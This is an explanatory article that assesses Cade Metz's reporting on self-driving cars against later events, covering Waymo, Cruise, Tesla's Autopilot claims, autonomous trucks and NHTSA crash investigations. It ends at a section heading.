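# Cade Metz's Reporting on Self-Driving Cars and Their Missed Deadlines

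## The reporter, the technology and the early promises

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, has covered self-driving cars for years. In that time, carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing firms named dates by which cars would drive themselves, and they missed most of those dates. Metz and his colleagues tried to find out why by interviewing people building the cars and former Tesla employees, and by going for rides. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so readers can check the older articles against what happened.

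The Times hired Metz from Wired magazine in 2017. The hiring notice, which Talking Biz News published, called him an emerging technologies reporter and listed autonomous cars among the subjects he had covered at Wired. Metz has an English degree but also took mathematics and programming courses and worked as a programming intern at IBM, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). Driverless cars were one part of his beat, along with artificial intelligence, robotics and virtual reality. In 2026 the paper chose him to start an artificial intelligence beat on its Science desk, according to SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz*.

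Six articles carry most of the reporting on cars:

- May 2021: an article on the whole industry, which Jordan News reprinted. Metz interviewed engineers and executives at several companies, among them Waymo, the self-driving company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.
- December 2021: The New York Times' *Inside Tesla as Elon Musk Pushed an Unflinching Vision for Self-Driving Cars*, with Neal Boudette. It rests on interviews with former Tesla employees. Where sources go unnamed, The New York Times gives a head count, such as "three people who worked on the video".
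- September 2022: Metz (2022), in *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car*, described a night ride in a car from Cruise, then the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors (GM). His is the only byline, and a photographer rode with him.
- November 2022: an account of six hours in a customer's Tesla in Jacksonville, Florida, which also ran as Jordan News' *What riding in a self-driving Tesla tells us about the future*. Video cameras recorded the whole drive.
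- November 2023: The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators. Now It's Dealing With the Fallout* (2023), with Tripp Mickle and Yiwen Lu. The reporters drew on current and former employees, business partners, and people who had attended a company meeting days earlier.
- September 2024: The New York Times' *How Self-Driving Cars Get Help From Humans Hundreds of Miles Away*, on the technicians who assist the cars of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Jalopnik's *It Takes An Army Of Engineers To Make Self-Driving Cars Actually Self-Drive* quoted it at length and credited the newspaper without naming a reporter, so it stands here as the newspaper's work rather than as Metz's alone.

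These articles support different kinds of claims. An interview with an executive is good evidence of what the industry believed, or wanted people to believe, in a given year. Former employees can describe decisions a company kept private, though they saw only their own part of the company. An account of a ride in a self-driving car shows how that car performed that day.

### What "self-driving" means

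The term "self-driving" has no agreed definition, and companies have used it to sell different products. Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. Driver assistance is software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driverless car operates with no human at the wheel, although remote staff may advise it. A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hail with an app.

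In 2014, Tesla announced Autopilot, a driver-assistance system designed mainly for highways. The version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that Tesla sells to car owners is a paid package that extends the technology to city streets. Despite its name, it is also a driver-assistance system.

Engineers usually place a system on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which runs from 0, no automation, to 5. Three of the levels matter here:

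- Level 2: the software controls steering and speed together, but the human supervises it continuously and must catch whatever it misses.
- Level 4: the software does all of the driving, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe stop without counting on a human to take the wheel. It does this only within set limits, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers call those limits the operational design domain.
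- Level 5: the same as Level 4 with the limits gone, so that the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

The levels record who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. A Tesla that crosses a city without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its owner has to watch the road, and a robotaxi stalled behind traffic cones is still at Level 4. The levels also matter for the missed deadlines, because many of the early promises left listeners picturing something close to Level 5, a car that goes wherever its owner likes, while the cars that eventually arrived were Level 4 and were introduced in one part of one city at a time.

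### Two ways to build the car

Waymo and Cruise began by choosing an area. Waymo's first public driverless service opened in October 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where, as Metz's 2021 article in Jordan News points out, the streets are wide, pedestrians are few and there is almost no rain or snow. To map an area, the company drives cars through the streets with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and engineers turn the measurements into a detailed three-dimensional map. On later trips the software matches sensor readings against the map to locate the car, often more precisely than satellite positioning could. Because the map already includes the curbs and lanes, the software can use most of its processing for whatever moves or has changed.

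The cars carry several kinds of sensor because each is good at something different. In a guide for emergency workers, Zoox (2025) explains that lidar builds a live three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, radar measures an object's distance and speed, and high-resolution cameras help identify it.

Testing comes next. Metz wrote that each new service took months of preparation and testing, on top of negotiations with state officials. Cruise followed the industry's usual sequence when it returned to the road in 2024, after a serious accident had halted its service the previous autumn. According to a Times article reprinted in The Star (2024), Cruise began again in Phoenix with human drivers, who spent a month taking a handful of vehicles around to learn local road features. On May 13 it moved to supervised testing, in which the software drove with two safety drivers aboard each car. The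 company hoped to follow this with rides with nobody at the wheel, in one city, by the end of the year. It never got that far, and GM has since left the robotaxi business.

Self-driving services remain limited even after the safety driver is removed. In September 2022, Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco with about 30 cars, only on certain streets and only between 10 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. The cars drove no faster than about 30 miles an hour and shut down in heavy rain, fog and snow.

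Remote assistance handles some of the remaining problems. When a Zoox car meets an unfamiliar construction zone, a technician in a command center gets an alert, looks at the car's video and other sensor data, and uses a mouse to draw a route around the obstacle. The car then drives the route itself. "We are providing guidance," one of the technicians told the Times, in a passage that Jalopnik quotes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven autonomous-vehicle companies in 2026 and found that the industry still relied on such workers. There is more dispute about how often the cars need their help.

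Tesla instead started with a car that an ordinary person would buy and drive anywhere, which ruled out most of the steps above. Lidar was too expensive for most consumer vehicles. Financial Advisor reported that the lidar on one generation of Cruise's test cars cost about $30,000 a vehicle, though GM expected a newer type to bring that down to hundreds of dollars. Mapping every American road in three dimensions and testing cars on each of them was impractical, according to Jordan News's account of the Jacksonville ride, and so was providing a remote technician for every customer.

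A Tesla relies on its cameras. The car in Jacksonville had eight of them, on its front, back and sides. The owner enters a destination, and the software plans the route and drives it while the owner keeps hands near the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Tesla studies how the software performs, revises it, sends the new version to the cars, and repeats the process. The driver's supervision takes the place of the map, the boundary and the remote technician that a robotaxi relies on. Former Tesla employees told the Times that people inside the company also disagreed about whether cameras alone could ever be enough.

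The robotaxi design can get rid of the driver sooner because it limits where and when the car drives. To remove the driver, a company needs confidence that dangerous mistakes will be very rare across everything the car might meet. In a few square miles of mapped streets, at low speed and in good weather, engineers can test the common situations repeatedly, and the car can pull over and wait for help if something odd turns up. A car meant for any road doesn't have these limits, so it is held back by edge cases, which are rare situations that the software was not ready for. Andrew Clare, chief technology officer of the self-driving company Nuro, said in the Jordan News reprint that engineers can solve nine-tenths of the problem easily, but that the last tenth is very hard. Unlike a driverless car, a Level 2 system can go on sale with much of that last tenth unsolved, since the driver is there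 to deal with it.

Robotaxi companies need more maps, testing and staff for each new city they enter. The vehicles were also expensive. A person familiar with Cruise's operations told The New York Times in 2023 that each of its cars cost $150,000 to $200,000. Snow makes expansion harder too. Aicha Evans, the chief executive of Zoox, told Fortune in 2024 that a road can differ from its map depending on how snow falls and how plows move it, and that no robotaxi company had yet worked out how to handle this.

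Tesla's software faces none of these costs in principle. If it becomes good enough, the company can send it over the network to every suitable car it has already sold. In 2022, when Cruise had its 30 or so passenger cars in San Francisco, Musk was talking about putting FSD in more than a million vehicles by the end of the year. But whether the software will become good enough is very uncertain, and Tesla has partly conceded this in practice. Its own robotaxis, which started in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard, rely on cameras but keep to limited service areas. Owners of its ordinary cars still have to watch the road.

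### The dates that companies named

The optimism of the mid-2010s had some basis, because autonomous vehicles had improved quickly over the previous decade. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for autonomous vehicles across 142 miles of desert, and none of the 15 entries got much further than seven miles. A Stanford team won the rerun a year later, and by 2007 vehicles were handling a 60-mile urban course with traffic rules. Google hired members of the Stanford team in 2009 for the project that became Waymo. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, tells this history and then lists the predictions that followed.

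In about 2016, however, Fortune reported that estimates of when fully autonomous cars would arrive ranged from the following year to 2050.

Later retellings tend to turn companies' goals into forecasts, so it helps to check which one each company stated. A goal is something the speaker intends to bring about, and missing it means the work took longer than planned. A forecast is a claim about how the world will be, including how customers, regulators and competitors will behave, so a missed forecast means the speaker misjudged all of that.

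In a TED talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, said that his oldest son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. That put the target in late 2019. On a generous reading, he nearly met it, since Metz dates Waymo's first truly driverless service to the end of that year. But the service ran only in the Phoenix suburbs.

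Lyft's forecast was unusually testable. John Zimmer, the ride-hailing company's president, wrote in a September 2016 essay that fully autonomous cars would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years. This required working technology, enough vehicles, permission to run them across the country, and willing passengers. In April 2021, a few months before the five years were up, Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in a deal valued at $550 million.

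Ford's goal is the easiest to mistake for a prediction. Rinehart writes that the company "predicted" mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. In its August 2016 announcement, Ford said it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle, which would be limited in where it could go, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford missed that goal, and in 2022 it withdrew from Argo AI, the startup it had backed to build the technology.

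Other forecasts were bolder than the carmakers' and made company targets seem conservative. According to Rinehart, Business Insider projected 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020. A 2016 World Economic Forum report forecast that driverless vehicles would produce $3.1 trillion in benefits to society by 2021.

GM made its promise slightly later, and of the early promises it was the best documented before its deadline. The company planned a ride-sharing pilot for late 2019, and The Information described its aim as a taxi service "at scale in dense urban environments". Citing internal data and people who knew the program, the same article reported that Cruise's cars frequently swerved and hesitated, and sometimes slowed or stopped for a bush at the side of the street. The reporters concluded that GM would have difficulty meeting the 2019 date. Cruise got its California permit to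 charge for driverless rides in June 2022, about two and a half years late.

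## What the industry told Metz in 2021, and what followed

When Metz published "The Costly Pursuit of Self-Driving Cars Continues On. And On. And On." in May 2021, two of the best-known companies in the field had just left it. Lyft had sold its self-driving unit in April, and Uber had handed its own to Aurora, a startup run by Chris Urmson, in December 2020. Uber had spent heavily to enter the field, hiring away 40 robotics experts from Carnegie Mellon University and buying a trucking startup for $680 million in stock. Waymo then sued Uber, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the end, Metz wrote, Uber "essentially paid Aurora" to take the unit. Jordan News has the longer text of the article. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser version, *The costly pursuit of self-driving cars continues on and on and on*, omits a passage on trucks that matters for checking the forecasts.

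Metz and Erin Griffith had covered the start of this retreat in The New York Times' *This Was Supposed to Be the Year Driverless Cars Went Mainstream* (2020). They traced the trouble to an investment bubble that began in 2016, when GM paid roughly $1 billion for Cruise, which had 40 employees. Such deals worked out to about $10 million per engineer, so a three-person startup valued itself at $30 million. By 2020 the average self-driving startup was spending $1.6 million a month, four times the rate in financial technology or health care, and many had no revenue.

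The pandemic added to the delays. After the Arizona death in 2018, most companies had decided to keep two people in every test car, which social distancing often made impossible. Some engineers turned to simulation. The reporters watched a simulated car from Voyage, a startup that tested in retirement communities, wait behind a parked vehicle for oncoming traffic to pass and then fail to move once the road was clear. But the pandemic explains only a small part of the missed deadlines. Waymo's chief executive estimated that his company had lost two months or more, and Voyage's chief executive estimated four months, while the industry was running years late.

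### Why the work took so long

In about 2014, Waymo's engineers found that spring blossoms made their cars brake too readily. Soap bubbles and road flares had the same effect. Nathaniel Fairfield, a software engineer who had worked on the project since 2009, told Metz that "you have to peel back every layer before you can see the next layer." A car has to handle ordinary driving fairly well before engineers can put it in situations that reveal the next problem.

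Fairfield's point explains much of why the dates were missed. A team can estimate how long it needs for the problems it knows about, but in this work new problems kept appearing as the cars improved, so even an honest estimate was likely to be too short. Dave Ferguson, another early engineer on the Google project and by then president of the delivery company Nuro, offered an explanation for why so many executives announced dates anyway. He said many people had expected self-driving technology to improve the way an internet service or a smartphone app does, but robotics is much harder. He also defended some optimism, because without it nobody would keep working on a problem that might never be solved.

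Metz reported that some researchers would say nothing had gone wrong, because nobody can fully predict how an experiment will turn out. That is a fair defense of the research, but a weaker one for the companies that had told the public which year to expect self-driving cars.

### Common use around 2030

PitchBook, a firm that tracks investment, estimated for the 2021 article that the big companies still developing self-driving cars would each spend another $6 billion to $10 billion before the technology became commonplace, around the end of the decade. Metz added that even this estimate might be too optimistic.

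The spending estimate looks reasonable, perhaps low. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in his 2023 Understanding AI essay, *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, that GM expected to spend $2 billion on Cruise in 2022 alone. If GM had stayed in the business and kept spending at that rate, it would have reached the top of PitchBook's range in five years. Waymo had not disclosed its costs, but Lee guessed they were above $1 billion a year.

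The date is still open, but it looks better now than it did to Metz. In May 2021, Waymo's driverless service covered some suburbs of Phoenix. In September 2026, the company began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). It let people in gradually at first, then six weeks later opened the service to anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The number of cities somewhat overstates Waymo's reach, because the company doesn't cover the whole of any of them, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) points out. Its total coverage had passed 1,400 square miles by May, Electrek reported, and in October it set out to add nearly 250 more within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly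 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

The best ridership figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which collects trip data from robotaxi operators. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses this data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier. Growth had been slower since the spring, with September's rate only about 8% above April's peak. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests several possible causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, but the data aren't enough to determine which is right.

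Waymo has also set itself a deadline of the end of 2026 to reach one million paid rides a week. In March it was providing 500,000 a week across all its cities, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Given how slowly the California figures rose over the summer, the company would need very fast growth elsewhere to meet the deadline.

Whether this counts as "commonplace" depends on where one lives. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) tabulates Bloomberg's estimates, which put more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but about 50 each in Orlando and Houston. The whole fleet is in the thousands, while the country has hundreds of thousands of taxis and ride-hailing cars. Most Americans still live where there is no driverless service.

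Urmson told Metz that the change would "happen over 30 years and possibly longer". Nobody can check this forecast before the 2050s, and nothing since 2021 contradicts it. It is also easy to get right, because it allows for driverless taxis in some cities now and human drivers nearly everywhere else for decades.

Lyft forecast that autonomous rides could arrive by 2023. This is harder to judge, because the article doesn't make clear whether a ride with a safety driver would count. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers by then, but Waymo and Cruise ran them, not Lyft. Jody Kelman, a Lyft executive, was more accurate about what the service would be like. She told Metz that the cars would keep to certain streets, speeds and weather, and "won't be able to go that many places". This accurately described Cruise's San Francisco service a year later.

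Metz also reported that Uber and Lyft hoped to return by teaming up with companies still building the cars. Uber now offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta and has agreements with more than a dozen other robotaxi makers, including Ferguson's company, Nuro, which has moved from groceries to passengers. In November 2026, Uber began testing cars from Nuro and the carmaker Lucid with no safety driver, but the public launch has slipped from 2026 to early 2027, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

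### The Lincoln Tunnel and Highway 101

Metz wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars could usually handle suburban Phoenix but lacked the "human chutzpah" to merge into the Lincoln Tunnel in New York or dash for an exit from U.S. Route 101 in Los Angeles.

The tunnel remains untested with paying passengers. New York was not among the 11 Waymo cities that Quartz (2026) listed in July, or among the three that followed in September.

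Freeway driving has changed more. Lee explained in 2023 that freeways were still off limits because a driverless car that gets confused usually slows down and stops, which is tolerable on a residential street but dangerous at freeway speed. A company therefore has to be extremely confident before it sends a car onto the freeway without a driver. Avoiding freeways made trips slower. On a 21-mile trip across the Phoenix area, a Tesla with a human supervising took the interstate and arrived in 27 minutes, while a Waymo car on surface streets took twice as long.

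Waymo began opening freeway routes to the public in November 2025 and had them in three cities, including Los Angeles, by early 2026, according to *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities*. So Metz's example was mostly out of date, at least for ordinary exits in ordinary traffic.

Waymo's cars then had trouble with freeway construction zones. The company described the incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On two days in April 2026, six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way. The software had sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes given more weight to avoiding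 another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 and later recalled 3,871 vehicles by sending them new software.

Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, according to the recall report, but passengers waited longer. Waymo announced on July 29 that it was gradually bringing back freeway routes, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Hubbard found that California ridership fell in July and August and jumped in September, which fits the timing of the pause, although other factors may have contributed.

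This is much like the pattern Fairfield described to Metz. Thirteen Waymo cars mishandled a freeway construction zone, a mistake that was possible only after Waymo's cars had become good at driving on freeways.

### Trucks before cars

The clearest miss in the 2021 article is the prediction by Urmson and others that driverless trucks would reach the market before vehicles built to carry ordinary passengers. No company had yet put a truck on the road without a safety driver. But freight trucks have no passengers to be bothered by jerky braking, and highway routes are simpler than city streets. Urmson also said that mastering one stretch of highway makes the next one easier.

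Aurora started regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and announced them as the first commercial self-driving service with heavy trucks on public roads. Waymo's taxis had by then been open to the public in Phoenix for four and a half years. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put human observers back in the cabs, and in July 2026 Paccar's chief executive was still not ready to take them out, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). To run trucks without observers, Aurora bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and had a contractor fit them with its equipment.

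Aurora had 25 trucks operating that July, and Urmson expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. The company had a quarterly loss of $270 million on revenue of $2 million. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reported that it had lost $816 million in 2025. Demand seems real, since the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system.

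Most of the other truck companies gave up or changed course. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which shut down, and TuSimple, which retreated from the United States. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, had told Metz that the company was building a new version of its technology for other places and for long-haul trucks. Waymo did expand to other places, but it abandoned the trucks. Kodiak, another truck developer, turned from interstates to hauling sand for oil and gas drilling. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak had 10 driverless trucks working for one customer in late 2025 and was aiming to start long-haul driverless runs in the second half of 2026.

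Paxton argues that people misjudged highways because they thought about how often a driver has to do something difficult, rather than how bad a rare failure can be, which is what counts for a machine with nobody aboard. A loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, and if it breaks down it can block several lanes. Safety rules also call for warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, which is awkward when there's no one in the cab to set them out.

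Regulation held trucks back too. California banned tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. In August it issued its first permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, which require a safety driver behind the wheel. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union had already asked a court to repeal the new rules, arguing that the state had failed to study their economic effects properly.

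### What the executives had to gain

Everyone Metz quoted or paraphrased by name in the 2021 article worked for a company with a stake in the subject. Urmson, who said trucks would come first, was developing them. Elliot Katz, who told Metz that "you still need a human in the loop", had founded a startup that sold software for helping stuck cars remotely. Katz turned out to be right and Urmson wrong, so a claim from an interested speaker may be true, but it needs independent support. In 2021 nobody could offer much of that for a forecast about trucks. Metz seems to have recognized this, because he attributed the prediction to the people making it and added that even a long, fairly straight highway was extraordinarily difficult.

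Admissions of failure are usually more believable because they hurt the speaker. By 2021 they were less damaging than they would have been in 2016, because everyone could see that the dates had passed. A company that needed many more years of funding also had reason to want patient investors. Urmson's 30 years and Ferguson's remarks about difficulty may have been sincere, but they were also convenient. The blossoms and soap bubbles are stronger evidence because they are specific failures that an engineer saw in tests, and they don't help the company's image.

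### Had the press written the technology off?

Lee wrote his 2023 essay because he thought public opinion had become too pessimistic. He accepted that the promises of the previous decade had failed, but he was optimistic because Waymo and Cruise were already running driverless services for paying customers. He argued that they therefore understood what the job required far better than they had in 2018, when Waymo ordered 62,000 minivans for a fleet that numbered in the hundreds five years later.

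Lee named two journalists he disagreed with. Christopher Mims of The Wall Street Journal had written in 2021 that self-driving cars "could be decades away", and Max Chafkin of Bloomberg had written in 2022 that they "are going nowhere". Lee didn't mention Metz, and his argument mostly misses Metz's article, which described companies running out of money while the richest kept improving their cars, and reported the Phoenix service as a milestone. Lee's point does count against the weary headline and the suggestion that 2030 might be too early.

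Waymo's growth since then has supported Lee's view. The company was giving about 10,000 rides a week when he wrote and hoped to reach 100,000 by the summer of 2024. Less than two years after that target date, it was giving 500,000. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst Lee interviewed, thought Waymo and Cruise might each be in 10 to 12 cities by the end of 2025. Waymo reached 10 early in 2026. In the same essay, Lee worried that pressure to expand might push the companies onto harder streets before they were ready. Cruise stopped carrying passengers a few months later, in the autumn of 2023.

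## What former Tesla employees said

Tesla was harder to report on than the companies whose executives talked to Metz for the May 2021 article. It had closed its public relations department, according to The Drive's *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 'Full Self-Driving' Video Was Staged*. For their December 2021 investigation, Metz and Boudette interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot over the previous decade. All spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. The reporters repeatedly emailed Musk and a senior Tesla lawyer over several weeks, with a detailed list of questions, but got no reply. Tesla had long said that drivers must stay alert and take over if Autopilot makes a mistake.

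Many of the 19 said Musk had repeatedly misled buyers about what the software could do. The article also makes more specific claims, which are easier to check, and Metz and Boudette counted the sources for each. These are the main ones, from the text that Deccan Herald reprinted:

- The name, three people: Autopilot began as an "advanced driver assistance" project to meet new European safety standards. When executives led by Musk chose the name "Autopilot", some engineers objected that it was misleading. They preferred "Copilot" or something else.
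- Cameras alone, three people: Musk repeatedly told the team that humans drive with only two eyes, so cars should be able to drive with only cameras. Four people said he also questioned whether radar was worth the trouble and expense.
- Backup hardware, two people: in mid-2015 a manager, Hal Ockerse, proposed adding a chip and other parts that would monitor Autopilot's components and provide backup if some of them failed. Musk said this would slow the project down, and berated Ockerse for suggesting it. Ockerse soon left.
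- Level 5 hardware, two people: in October 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla had all the hardware it needed for Level 5. The engineers were surprised, and some thought he was promising something impossible.
- The promotional video, two people on the route and three on the crash: a 2016 film showed a Tesla apparently driving itself. Tesla had made a three-dimensional map of the route beforehand, which its customers' cars could not do, and during filming the car hit a roadside barrier and needed repairs.

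These numbers are small, and the same few people may be the source of several claims. Some claims also depend less on anonymous sources than others. Musk made the Level 5 announcement in public, for example, so only the account of the engineers' reaction depends on the two unnamed people.

In 2022 FX and The New York Times released a documentary on the same subject, *Elon Musk's Crash Course*, in which some former employees spoke under their own names. JT Stukes, a former senior product engineer, said Musk's public statements became goals that the staff had to meet, according to Michigan Public's *'Elon Musk's Crash Course' shows the tragic cost of his leadership*. Another former employee said Tesla sent Autopilot updates to Musk's own cars, so the staff fixed whatever bothered him instead of larger problems. Metz, who appears in the film, said that "Elon can change his mind at any moment."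 Musk declined to be interviewed.

### Are cameras enough?

Rain, snow and bright sun can spoil a camera's picture. Radar works better in these conditions, and some people at Tesla wanted the cars to have both cameras and radar, which they did for several years. Tesla started developing its own radar in 2016, but the expert it had hired for this left after 16 months, and others on the radar team followed.

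Three of the people Metz and Boudette interviewed said some engineers agreed with Musk, arguing that radar wasn't always accurate and that its data was hard to reconcile with the cameras'. A second sensor is useful only if the software can tell which one is right when they disagree. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software can brake, perhaps unnecessarily, or rely on the camera, in which case the radar hasn't helped.

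Eight former Autopilot engineers told the reporters that Musk's comparison with human eyes was deeply flawed, although some of them said they'd had colleagues who agreed with him. We can't tell from this how opinion was divided across the team, because people who have left a company and agree to talk to a newspaper may be more critical than those who stay.

Schuyler Cullen, who had led a team exploring autonomous driving at Samsung, objected most bluntly: "Cameras are not eyes! Pixels are not retinal ganglia!" He added that Tesla's computer was nothing like the visual cortex. People can drive by sight because they have human eyes and a human brain, and a car has neither. Amnon Shashua, chief executive of Mobileye, a former Tesla supplier, thought cameras alone could eventually work, though cars might need other sensors in the short term. Both men had business interests in the question. Cullen's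 startup was building a new kind of camera-based sensor, and Mobileye was testing technology similar to Tesla's.

Musk's view was less absolute than the slogan about two eyes. He said that cameras with a very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed, according to Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar*. When Tesla dropped radar from new cars in May 2021, some alarmed engineers asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind. Former employees later blamed the removal of radar for an increase in crashes and near misses.

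Some drivers also complained that their cars braked suddenly for no reason. BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* links this to the loss of radar, and counts 314 complaints in early 2022 and 3 in the first half of 2026. BASENOR is a vendor and not a strong source, but if the numbers are right, Tesla largely fixed the problem with software. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect.

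Poor visibility looks like a more persistent problem. In 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of FSD because the cameras' performance dropped significantly in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect that visibility was poor, or didn't alert the driver until just before impact. The engineers who worried about bright sun seem to have been right. But Tesla now runs some driverless taxis that rely on cameras, so Shashua may well have been right too.

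### The video

The claims about the video are the best confirmed. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a deposition in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. Reuters saw the transcript, and Claims Journal (2023) carried its report. Elluswamy said the car in the video had used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. He also said that a test car had crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with no driver. The 2021 sources had described a crash into a barrier on Tesla property, which was probably the same one.

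Elluswamy added that Musk had asked for the demonstration and that drivers had taken control during test runs. When a lawyer asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." He defended the video as showing what was "possible to build into the system". But according to its opening caption, the car was driving itself, and Musk had promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

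Public records had supported the former employees' account since January 2017, when Tesla filed its 2016 test data with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The Drive revisited the filing after the Times article appeared. Tesla had tested its autonomous cars for only 550 miles in California that year, 530 of them in October. It recorded 182 disengagements, which are moments when the automated driving stops and a human takes over, or roughly one every three miles. Of these, 97% occurred from October 14 to 17, just before the video came out. The data shows that the software often needed help, but not whether the car ever finished the route without it.

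Elluswamy was a named witness who still held a senior job at Tesla and had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. His testimony also makes the rest of the article somewhat more believable, though the people who described Musk's meetings may not have been the ones who knew about the video.

### Crashes and distracted drivers

When the investigation came out, NHTSA was looking into at least 12 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked fire trucks, police cars and other emergency vehicles. By the time it finished, it had analyzed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for instance because there was too little data or because another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

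- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions.

At least 13 of the crashes killed someone and involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

The agency's explanation was that Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people confident but didn't do enough to keep them watching the road. It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. This partly supports Tesla's position, because an attentive driver could have avoided or softened many of the crashes. But it also means that Tesla was relying on drivers to pay attention when its own design did too little to make sure they did.

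NHTSA had been less critical of Tesla after Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016, when his Model S failed to recognize a tractor-trailer crossing its path. According to Michigan Public, the agency found that Autopilot wasn't at fault because the driver was supposed to be paying attention.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA shared its findings. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised better warnings. When NHTSA closed the main investigation in April 2024, it opened a second one, which appears to still be open, to check whether the recall had worked.

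None of this settles the argument over cameras. NHTSA saw the same pattern in every version of Tesla's hardware, including cars with radar, so the lack of radar can't be the whole explanation.

A Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a distracted driver's crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted, and Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash, according to Fortune (2025).

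In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, after the company had turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla complained that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

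Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury, including one over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck. Accidents of this kind had prompted NHTSA's investigation. Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the trial would have examined Musk's marketing claims.

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

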